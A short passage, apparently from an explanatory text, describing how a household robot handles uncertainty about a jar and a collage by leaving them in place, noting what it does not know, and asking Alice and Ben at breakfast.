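The robot can reduce this unfairness by making its caution temporary. It can leave the jar and the collage where they are today, record that it doesn't know what Alice and Ben want done with them, and ask at breakfast, when neither of them is busy.
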